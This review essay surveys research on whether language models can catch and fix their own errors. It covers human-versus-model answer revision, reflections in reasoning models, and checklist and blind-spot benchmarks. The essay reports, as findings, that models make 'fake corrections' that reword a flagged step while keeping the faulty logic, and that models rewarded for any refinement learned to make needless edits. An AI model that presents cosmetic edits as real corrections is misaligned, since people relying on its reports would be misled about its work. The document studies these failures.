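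Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) used the closest design, in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters at intervals between 50 and 1,000 steps of preference training, with and without an instruction to avoid stereotypes. More training reduced bias on one benchmark in every condition, and reduced it most with the plain instruction. In a test about admitting students to a law course, the instructed model treated Black and white students equally after about 600 steps, but further training reversed the bias. So preference training can strengthen a model's response to a request for better behaviour. But the model received the instruction before it answered, so it had no draft to revise.

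Other work shows that the reward can shape how models revise. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025), models rewarded for any refinement learned to make unnecessary ones, while models rewarded for actual improvement made more useful changes. *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization* (2024) trains a reviser on preference pairs to turn the rejected answer into the chosen one. The reviser would presumably learn whatever separates the two, including list formatting. Both methods train revision directly, whereas ordinary preference training mostly scores answers to requests, so any habits learned there would have to carry over to revision.

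Preference training can teach a model to correct errors rather than just polish its drafts. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applied a variant of DPO designed for reasoning and raised one mathematics model's self-correction rate from 8.1% to 14.2%. The rate fell in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B even though their overall performance improved, so how often a model corrects itself is a poor measure of success on its own.

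Researchers could now run the missing test on OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training (*Represented but misread*, 2026). Each version would revise its own drafts and a common set of drafts with known errors. The common set matters because a later version may leave fewer or harder errors in its own drafts, which would change its recovery rate even if it revised in the same way.

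The base model, which has had no training in following instructions, needs examples in its prompt to show it how to revise, but those examples could themselves teach it to make surface edits. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers a partial solution from a different experiment, which gave the base model three examples, once with their lists and other formatting and once without it. For revision, the examples should also include a correction, a change of wording and a draft left unchanged.

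Coders who don't know which model version wrote a revision would then record the depth of each change and check how it affected the text's accuracy. Standard labels can't replace that check. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) describes a common scheme in which "verification" covers both correcting a fact and adding a citation. Detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 10% to 15% would take about 700 wrong drafts per version at the usual statistical standards.

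Even then, a difference between public versions wouldn't isolate the effect of preference training, because each stage brings new data as well as a new objective. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own comparisons. In that study, most of OLMo 2's improvement at recalling information from its prompt came with supervised fine-tuning, and little came later. Polishing might also begin at that stage, if the example answers are already polished.

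A cleaner experiment would start from one fine-tuned model and train three copies on equal numbers of preference pairs. If the hypothesis is right, their revisions should differ roughly like this:

| Pairs used in training | Surface changes | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human choices | More | Flat or lower |
| Same facts, better presentation preferred | More still | Flat or lower |
| Same presentation, correct facts preferred | Little change | Higher, if the model learns to check |

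It would count against the hypothesis if ordinary human choices raised the recovery rate as much as the fact-based pairs did, or if none of the three copies polished more than the model they started from. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters may be too weak to find many errors at any stage of training, but some larger open models, such as OLMo 2 32B and Tülu 3 70B, also have public versions from successive stages. Developers of frontier models could repeat the test on their own intermediate versions, where a failure to correct errors would be easier to attribute to training rather than to a lack of ability.

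## Second looks at an answer by people, chat models and reasoning models

People who check their own work also leave mistakes in place and change right answers to wrong ones, so it helps to compare a model's second look at an answer with a person's. Short questions with known answers suit this comparison because a changed answer is either right or wrong, regardless of style.

### People and models answer twice

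*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) had crowdworkers and five models answer the same questions. It then showed them each question again, adding only an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's, which they could keep or change.

Participants did three tasks. In the first, they read 908 film reviews and guessed each one's rating out of ten. In the second, they were given 709 mathematics questions from a collection called MalAlgoQA, each with a selected answer that might be wrong, and chose which of four explanations led to that answer. In the third, TISER, they answered 250 questions about the order of events in a passage.

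The table shows scores before and after the second look. For film ratings, the score is the average squared gap between the guessed and actual ratings, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy.

| | Film ratings (error) | Matching explanations | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 2.43 to 2.00 | 83.0% to 88.0% | 38.2% to 40.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 1.76 to 1.86 | 75.0% to 74.3% | 45.6% to 46.4% |
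| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 to 2.24 | 77.6% to 77.5% | 49.2% to 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 to 2.06 | 82.9% to 81.5% | 53.6% to 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 to 2.02 | 80.1% to 78.7% | 52.8% to 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 to 1.94 | 94.8% to 95.3% | 53.6% to 52.0% |

People improved on their first scores by 17.8%, 6.0% and 4.7% on the three tasks. All five models got worse at rating films, with scores falling 5.1% to 29.2%. On the other two tasks, the models' scores changed by between −3.0% and +2.2%.

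The human gains are less impressive than they look. The 4.7% gain is a rise of 1.8 percentage points, or four or five questions out of 250, and the paper's significance tests cover only the models. People also had more room to improve at rating films, since even after revising, their average ratings were less accurate than the first ratings of four of the five models. But that can't fully explain the improvement, because the three best annotators started about as accurate as Claude and still cut their error from 1.60 to 1.21.

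It's also unclear how much of the gain came from people revising their own answers. Tao and colleagues combine revisions of people's own answers with revisions of other people's when they report annotator agreement in the second round. Their table of gains doesn't show whether it also combines them. If it does, some people improved after seeing another person's reasoning.

People changed their answers less often than the models did, and more of their changes helped. The models made helpful and harmful changes about equally often. Still, on MalAlgoQA they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

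A model can single out its wrong answers this well and still gain nothing, because it has more right answers to break than wrong ones to fix. At 80% accuracy, its recovery rate must be four times its breakage rate for its accuracy to stay the same. If it picks at random among the other three options, only a third of its changes to wrong answers fix them, so it must change wrong answers at 12 times the rate it changes right ones.

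In an appendix, Tao and colleagues repeat the MalAlgoQA test on two newer models, though neither is among the strongest of late 2026. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, or about three of the 709 questions, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, or about eight questions. GPT-5-mini's large lead is surprising and may mean the two models ran with different amounts of reasoning.

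*Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019) covers a much larger sample of human second looks, from 27,830 people taking a licensing exam for doctors in the United States. The exam was divided into one-hour blocks of 40 to 45 questions, and people could return to any question within a block. In the block the researchers studied most closely, people went back to 16 questions on average and left 91% of those answers alone. They changed an average of 0.59 answers from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong, a net gain of about a fifth of a question, or about 0.4 percentage points.

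### "Another annotator's" answer

The instructions may explain part of the models' poor results. According to the prompts in the appendix, the second round presented the earlier answer as "another annotator's" and asked the reader to agree or disagree, adding that agreement was not required. Tao and colleagues state that people and models received identical prompts, so a model revising its own answer was apparently told that someone else had written it. A person might still recognize their own answer, but a model has no memory of the earlier round and must rely on the label. For the models, the experiment is therefore not quite a test of self-revision.

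Models also change more answers when the prompt invites them to disagree. As a control, Tao and colleagues repeated the film ratings with a neutral prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error. The models changed far fewer ratings, and the loss shrank but did not disappear. The researchers conclude that the original wording caused part of the loss and that the rest was a real drift away from the correct rating, but they don't report how large each part was.

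People also do worse when the instructions push them to change their answers. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked participants to estimate quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then to give a second, different guess. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports that the average squared error in the original experiment rose from 555 for first guesses to 638 for second guesses. Averaging each person's two guesses lowered the error to 508, so the second guesses still contained useful information that the first guesses lacked. Steegen and colleagues confirmed the benefit of averaging in a larger, preregistered study.

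### Telling the model only whether it was right

To separate detecting errors from repairing them, Tao and colleagues used a minimal form of guided revision, telling each model whether its first answer to a MalAlgoQA question was right but not what the right answer was.

A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the remaining three would be right 33.3% of the time. The actual recovery rates were:

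| Model | Wrong answers made right after the hint |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |

Llama and Mistral recovered the right answer about half as often as random guessing would have. They must often have repeated the rejected answer or moved to another tempting wrong one, but the recovery rate doesn't show which. GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than guessing.

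With the hint, every model was still between 1.1 and 7.4 points more accurate than when it revised without it. Much of that gain came from leaving right answers unchanged, since the models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right. Telling the weaker models which answers were right therefore helped more than telling them which were wrong.

The results don't support a single explanation for failed revision. On MalAlgoQA, the models had some ability to notice errors, but their ability to repair them varied. On film ratings, they barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. Tao and colleagues say much the same, but they also argue that a deeper principle underlies all the failures.

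### Can revision help without new information?

According to one principle, a model that rereads its own answer can't become less uncertain about the right one without outside information. If this were true, self-revision could never work on any task.

Let y be the right answer, a the model's first answer, and x the question together with everything the model learned in training. H(y | x) is the uncertainty about y that remains once x is known. The model produced a from x, perhaps with some random choices that have nothing to do with y. Anyone who already has x therefore learns nothing more about y from a:

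H(y | x, a) = H(y | x)

This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data cannot add information about its source. The equation is correct, but it doesn't imply what Tao and colleagues conclude from it. A well-posed mathematics question determines its answer, so H(y | x) is zero before the model writes anything. This means that no uncertainty remains for a reasoner that can instantly work out everything that follows from the question, but a real model can't do that and may still get the answer wrong.

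For example, a reviser who does the division in the sunlight draft can change three minutes to eight without any new facts from outside.

Several theorists have made this point about computation in general. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the apparent paradox to the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power, and note that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute, so information in this sense can increase through computation alone. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) likewise argues that any increase has to be judged relative to whoever uses the computation.

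A second look at an answer helps only if it does something useful that the first attempt didn't. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) suggests that it might, because models are often better at checking answers than at producing them.

The film ratings are a different case, since a review doesn't fully determine its rating. Two people could write nearly the same review and give the film a seven and an eight. H(y | x) is therefore above zero, and rereading can't remove that part of the uncertainty. But a model that misread the review could still improve by reading it more carefully.

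The measurements can't settle the theoretical question either. Tao and colleagues define the gain from revision as a form of mutual information, a quantity that can never be negative, yet they report negative gains. What they actually calculate for MalAlgoQA is

log₂(probability of the right answer after revision / probability before)

If that probability rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the gain is 0.07 bits. If it falls, the gain is negative. They acknowledge that this measure is accuracy on another scale, not separate evidence, so their claim amounts to a prediction that accuracy won't rise without outside information.

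The people in their own experiment seem to contradict it, since by design they received no more information than the models. The medical candidates contradict it more clearly, as they had only the questions and their own answers. Claude was a small exception among the models. Tao and colleagues compared revising an answer with answering again without seeing the earlier one, over ten runs. On the order of events, Claude scored 54.8% when it saw its earlier answer and 53.0% when it didn't, a statistically significant difference, though the researchers write that they found no significant gains. One gain in fifteen comparisons is weak evidence by itself, but other experiments have found larger gains.

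### Where models do improve on a second look

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their answers on several kinds of task without outside feedback. The clearest gains came on logic formulas, where the model had to set variables to true or false so that every clause held. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one is easy. The second prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one, which gave it a method but no hint about the answer.

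The table compares these formulas with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. "Gained" and "lost" are percentages of all questions in the set.

| Model | Formulas, before and after | Gained / lost | Expert questions, before and after | Gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% to 65.0% | 32.5 / 2.1 | 9.5% to 12.5% | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% to 93.6% | 17.9 / 0.0 | 11.0% to 13.5% | 11.0 / 8.5 |
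| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% to 92.7% | 14.5 / 0.4 | 13.5% to 20.0% | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% to 82.9% | 22.6 / 0.4 | 16.5% to 23.5% | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% to 100% | 3.0 / 0.0 | 34.2% to 35.4% | 10.6 / 9.3 |

(Gemini Pro was version 3 for the formulas and version 2.5 for the expert questions.)

On average, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on the formulas. Claude Haiku turned none of its right answers on the formulas into wrong ones, but on the expert questions it abandoned right answers worth 8.5 of the 11 points it had started with. That looks like drawing a new answer, which is what Tao and colleagues say revision amounts to. So their description can fit a model on one task but not on another, depending on whether the model can check its answer.

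Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern across 23 kinds of puzzle. Revision helped more on puzzles that two other models had rated as easy to check or as needing more reasoning. Accuracy rose by 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4 on film recommendations. They didn't test whether a fresh attempt would have raised accuracy as much, but one at the formulas would probably have lost more right answers.

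A weak model can also gain from a second attempt without being good at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solve competition mathematics problems, then queried it again with an instruction to reconsider. Over 320,000 pairs of attempts, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right answers wrong.

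These counts give recovery and breakage rates of about 23% each, so the model was as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy still rose because two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. Resampling under the same conditions would have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, so the extra line did help. But the line also included an instruction to think step by step, which might have improved a first attempt just as much.

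Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out what happens if a model keeps revising at constant rates. In terms of the recovery rate r and breakage rate b, accuracy moves towards

r / (r + b)

regardless of where it started. Accuracy followed the predicted curve closely over five rounds in their tests. With both rates at 23%, the limit is 50%. A model that starts at 32% will climb towards it, while one that starts at 80% will fall towards it and be down to about 66% after a single round.

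Extra computation can therefore make up for a lack of new information, but revising may not be the best use of it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared reflection with fresh attempts in small models writing code. Models that saw their earlier program tended to reproduce much of it. Reflecting in words weakened this tendency, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model was still 6.1 points less accurate when it reflected than when it started again. A 7-billion-parameter model did equally well either way, though reflecting used two and a half times as much text.

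### What reasoning models do after reaching an answer

Reasoning models take second looks without a second prompt. In the long reasoning they write before replying, they often reach an answer, write something like "wait, let me double-check", and keep going. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this changes anything.

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from five mathematics sets, including two years of the AIME, a hard American competition, and the easier MATH-500. Another language model marked every line of working that gave a possible final answer. Kang and colleagues call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if both answers are right or the same wrong answer is repeated, and corrective if a wrong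 answer is followed by a right one.

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and in most cases less than 2% were corrective. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model, between the first answer in the working and the final one. The researchers counted between a sixth and nearly half of the total text as coming after the first answer.

The extra checking looks almost useless in these figures partly because most first answers were already right, which left nothing to correct. If 80% of first answers are right, a net gain of 3 percentage points equals 15% of the wrong ones. The last column below shows each model's net gain as a percentage of its wrong first answers.

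| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net gain as a share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
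| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |

The actual recovery rates must be at least this high, since a net gain has already subtracted any right answers that were spoiled.

Counting reflections instead of solutions makes corrections look even rarer. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions and gives an answer five times in each. Every answer after the first is a reflection, so there are 400 reflections. If 80 solutions start out right and the model fixes the other 20 at the first opportunity, only 20 of the 400 reflections (5%) are corrections and the other 95% are confirmations, even though the model fixed every error. The medical candidates left a similar share of their revisited answers unchanged, but that does not mean checking exam answers is pointless.

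Averages also hide large differences between the problem sets. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4% on MATH-500, a net gain equal to two-thirds of its wrong first answers. On the 2024 AIME, it rose from 81.7% to 82.1%, a net gain equal to about 2% of its wrong first answers. This fits the idea that a second look catches slips on manageable problems but seldom fixes a failed attempt at a hard one.

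The MATH-500 figure may be inflated, though. Human checkers disagreed with about 6% of the answers the marking model picked out in a sample. If the marking model mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, it records an error and a correction that never took place. Because 92% of first answers in the set are right, even a few such mistakes matter. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) gives another reason for caution, because in that study DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections were to the format.

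### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues look only at what a model writes after its first answer, so they miss any error it fixes earlier in its working. There could be many such fixes, since on the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote about 11,800 tokens before its first answer and 3,600 after it.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the working, using more than a million attempts, mostly by small models. They found one in about 6% of attempts. On mathematics, the small Qwen model was right in 14% of attempts with a change of strategy and 33% of those without. Attempts with a change did worse even when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem.

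Changing course may not have caused the worse results. A model may change course because an attempt is already going badly, and the attempt might have gone even worse without the change. The search also relied on explicit cues such as "wait" and visible changes of plan, so it would have missed errors that the model corrected without such cues. How often models correct themselves before they reach an answer is still largely unknown.

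### What training on reflective solutions teaches

Models trained on long solutions full of checking do better on mathematics, but it isn't obvious why if the checking seldom corrects anything. To investigate, Kang and colleagues made six sets of training examples by cutting solutions short after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer solutions covered fewer problems. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

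When Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, the models trained on the longest examples scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain (3.75 points) came from better first answers, and 0.3 points came from later corrections. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, later corrections contributed more, 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain. The researchers suggest that repeated checking exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

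These examples could hardly have taught correction, because the researchers had selected solutions that reached the right answer more than six times. A second experiment therefore varied the share of examples that contained a real correction, from none to all, but this made no consistent difference. Whatever the share, the trained Llama models followed a wrong answer with a right one 5% to 6% of the time, and the trained Qwen models did so 4% to 5% of the time. Unlike the 2% figure, these rates count only reflections that started from a wrong answer, so they are better evidence that the models were poor at correcting themselves.

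Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards right answers, also raised accuracy mainly by improving first answers. In two models, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points after this training, while the contribution from later corrections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3. Training can therefore make a model more accurate, and its written reasoning more visibly self-critical, without making it much better at fixing a wrong answer.

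### Later tests of reasoning models

If most checking only confirms an answer, developers could cut it to save computing. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. Solutions became 8% to 19% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. But when Kang and colleagues removed all the checking by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, its error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. So the few reflections that correct something matter, and they are hard to identify in advance.

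Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *FoE*. They compared the first full solution in a model's reasoning with the alternatives it tried later, using five models on the 2025 AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. Their figures imply that later solutions corrected between 1% and 8% of wrong first ones, which is close to the lower recovery rates in Kang and colleagues' study.

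Jiang and colleagues found that a wrong solution followed a right one more often than the reverse, whereas Kang and colleagues found small net gains from later solutions. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, Jiang and colleagues report that a wrong solution followed a right one in 15.5% of cases and a right solution followed a wrong one in 5.4%. These percentages exclude cases in which both solutions were right, so the 15.5% figure overstates how often a right solution is followed by a wrong one. That exclusion doesn't explain why the two studies found opposite effects. One possible reason is that a model can try a wrong alternative and still submit its original answer, which would count against it in one study but not the other.

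The most direct evidence on surface edits comes from another test in the same paper, in which Jiang and colleagues inserted a message into Qwen3-8B's working to tell it that an earlier step contained an error. While the model was still on its first solution, it made a true correction 67% of the time. In 32% of cases it made what they call a fake correction, changing the wording but continuing with the same faulty logic. In later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64% and refusals to 31%, leaving about 5% for true corrections.

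These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters. The test also used errors from early in the working, so the model had been building on them for longer by the time it reached a later solution. Still, the model detected that something was wrong and often responded with a paraphrase.

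## Errors that models can repair but do not find

Qwen3-8B failed at the repair when it learned that a step was wrong but only reworded it. In other experiments, models seem able to repair errors but don't notice them. To separate the two failures, researchers give a model the information it would have gained by finding the error itself, then test whether it can repair the error.

### Revision with and without a checklist

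*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems. Nearly half are in mathematics and statistics, and most of the others are California bar exam essays, Korean university entrance essays, and science questions. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions on what a good answer contains. Models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers then edited them. Experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 checklist items and judged 96% appropriate.

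GPT-4.1 marks each answer against the checklist and agreed with human markers 90% of the time. An answer passes only if it meets every item.

Every model had five rounds, one for the first answer and up to four for revisions. The self-revision prompt was an instruction to keep refining the answer, or to reply with a stop signal if there was "absolutely nothing left to refine". The guided-revision prompt listed the checklist items that the last answer had failed, reworded as instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

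| Model | First answer | After self-revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points from self-revision, and the worst lost 2.5. Most models sent the stop signal around the third or fourth round, although even the best model still failed at least one item in more than two-thirds of its answers. GPT-5 did surprisingly badly with guidance, perhaps because Lee and colleagues' 10,000-token cap on replies cut some of its answers short.

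Self-revision does some damage that the strict pass mark does not show. Llama 4 Maverick's answers met 47% of checklist items at first and 38% after self-revision, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 45% to 35%. In its first revision, DeepSeek-R1 repaired under 3% of the items it had missed and broke about 6% of those it had met. In its second, it repaired 14% and broke 43%. It also wrote much less reasoning text when revising than when answering, with a 70% drop from the first round to the second.

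Law was an exception. Self-revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's score on law by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0. In bar exam essays, candidates have to spot the legal issues in a story, and a model that rereads the story may well spot one it had missed.

Lee and colleagues then showed two of the models the whole checklist, without saying which items their answers had failed. By the fifth round, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% of the time, 44.5 percentage points more than without the checklist. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, a rise of 43.6 points. Most of the improvement came in the first revision.

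This suggests that detection is the weak step. The models wrote the missing passages themselves, so they must have been able to produce them earlier but failed to detect that the answer needed them. For both models, the checklist closed about two-thirds of the gap between self-revision and guided revision. The remaining third presumably comes from being told which items had failed.

Telling a model about some faults in its answer doesn't seem to make it look for others. When Lee and colleagues gave models only half of the checklist items as feedback, the models addressed those items accurately but still struggled with the rest.

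### What a checklist gives away

The problem with this argument is that a checklist also reveals what the answer should contain. In one ecology question, the model has to choose which three of eight groups of species fit their descriptions, and a checklist item gives the correct choice, "1, 4, and 8". A model that passes after reading that item has not found or repaired its error. In a programming puzzle, the model has to give the running time of the fastest possible program, and the checklist mentions the two shortcuts that make the program fast.

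Not every checklist item gives away the answer like this. For a statistics problem about which of six statements are true, the first item is only whether the response classifies all six correctly. But enough items in the printed examples do give away answers to suggest that the 44-point gains are larger than better detection alone would produce.

An item missing from an essay may not be an error. A marker may expect a particular counterargument, but rereading the draft would not bring it to mind, because nothing in the draft is wrong without it. Some apparent detection failures in RefineBench are therefore failures to guess what the marker wants.

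Models benefit less from hints that reveal less. When Tao and colleagues told models only that an answer was wrong, the weaker ones did no better than guessing. A cleaner test would be to mark the faulty sentence in a draft and let the model work out what is wrong and what should replace it.

### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) avoids the leak by giving no hint and changing only where the mistake appears. In one condition, the mistake is in the user's message. In the other, Tsui writes the same mistake into the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. If the model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

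The blind-spot rate measures the difference:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 75%. A blind spot of zero means the model reaches the right answer equally often in both cases.

Tsui tested 14 open models without special training in long reasoning on three sets of problems. The first set has trivial questions, such as "What is 1 + 1?" with the answer given as 3. The second has school mathematics problems, where GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into each correct solution. The third has harder problems, with solutions in which a language model had made a real mistake. The table gives average accuracy.

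| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake cut it by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less. None of these words indicates where the mistake is or what the answer should be, so this is better evidence than the checklists that the models could already repair the mistake.

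However, every reply in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. A developer would need to know that rate before adding the word to every reply.

Claude Sonnet 4, one of two commercial models that Tsui could test in this way, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. The blind spot was largest on the trivial questions, where the model corrected 99.7% of the mistakes in users' messages but 42.7% of the same mistakes in its own replies.

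### An explanation from training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use to teach models to answer requests. People who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers to ones that go wrong and recover, so few examples include a corrected mistake. To check this, Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" in public training sets. In five ordinary sets, the typical example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

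Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included self-corrections, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. On school mathematics, it recovered from 36% of the mistakes in its own replies, up from 2%. Nearly all the training examples were about other subjects, so the model had probably learned a habit of checking rather than more mathematics. Reasoning models, which have seen many examples of self-correction, had small blind spots or none.

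This explanation is a more specific version of the suspicion that training on human preferences favours polish. It concerns what the examples leave out, and it applies to imitating example answers as much as to preference training. It doesn't settle whether a habit of checking is enough to correct mistakes. The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied checked constantly but seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one. Checking may be enough for the mistakes Tsui studied, because the models could mostly correct them.

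Tsui also looked for a cause in the internal activity of two small models. For each problem, Tsui recorded this activity at the end of the mistake in both conditions, then averaged the differences across problems. Subtracting this average difference while Llama 3.1 8B processed its own mistakes raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 2% to 31%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. So the model represents whose turn a mistake occurred in, and this representation partly controls whether it corrects the mistake. "Wait" barely shifted the activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

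Other work also suggests that models have more information about their errors than they use. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found an internal signal in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B that was better than a model's stated confidence at predicting which errors the model would detect. The signal also predicted which errors the model could correct, and nothing in the model's visible behaviour did.

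The two conditions in Tsui's test differ in more than who made the mistake, though. The model responds to a user's mistake in a new reply, where pointing out mistakes is normal, but to correct a mistake in its own reply it has to interrupt itself without being asked to check anything. When the reply is just "The answer is 3", the natural next step is to stop, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest questions. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. A user's request for a revision matches neither condition, because the mistake is in the model's earlier reply and the model has now been asked to look for it, so the blind spot there may be much smaller than 64.5%.

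### Inserted errors and a model's own

A more serious objection is that the models didn't make these mistakes themselves. They are someone else's slips in easy problems, and by design the models can correct them. A model's own errors tend to occur where its knowledge or reasoning is inadequate, and it may still lack that knowledge or reasoning when it checks its answer.

Tsui replies that inserted errors are necessary to distinguish failing to use an ability from lacking it. That is true, but because the 64.5% figure comes from inserted errors, it doesn't measure how common such failures are in practice. Tsui therefore also collected real errors from three small models and showed each model its own errors as if a user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors.

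Tsui presents these figures as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even that bound may be too high, because showing a model its error in a new message also gives it another attempt at the problem. Some of the recoveries might have happened if the model had just answered again, and the comparison doesn't control for this. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters therefore seem unable to repair most of their own errors, even if they noticed them. Larger models may do better, but the test didn't include any.

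Researchers who train models to correct themselves face the same problem with inserted errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) scores models separately on inserted errors and on errors from the trained model's own reasoning, and reports that injecting errors did not elicit self-correction. The models corrected a step only after writing that it was wrong.

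### A review in a fresh session

People also find other writers' errors more easily than their own. In the early 1980s Elsa Bartlett compared how well schoolchildren noticed problems in their own stories and in stories by others. The difference was largest for unclear references, such as a "he" that could mean either of two characters. Writers already know which character they meant, so they read the sentence that way and can miss the ambiguity.

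Tsui draws a looser parallel with the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see biases in others that they overlook in themselves. Bartlett's result is closer to revision, but her explanation is hard to apply to models. A model that leaves "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected isn't reading a private meaning into it. The explanation fits better when a long conversation precedes the draft, because the model can fill gaps in the text from the instructions and earlier discussion.

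Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether removing that conversation helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten computer programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The same model then reviewed each one three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews in all.

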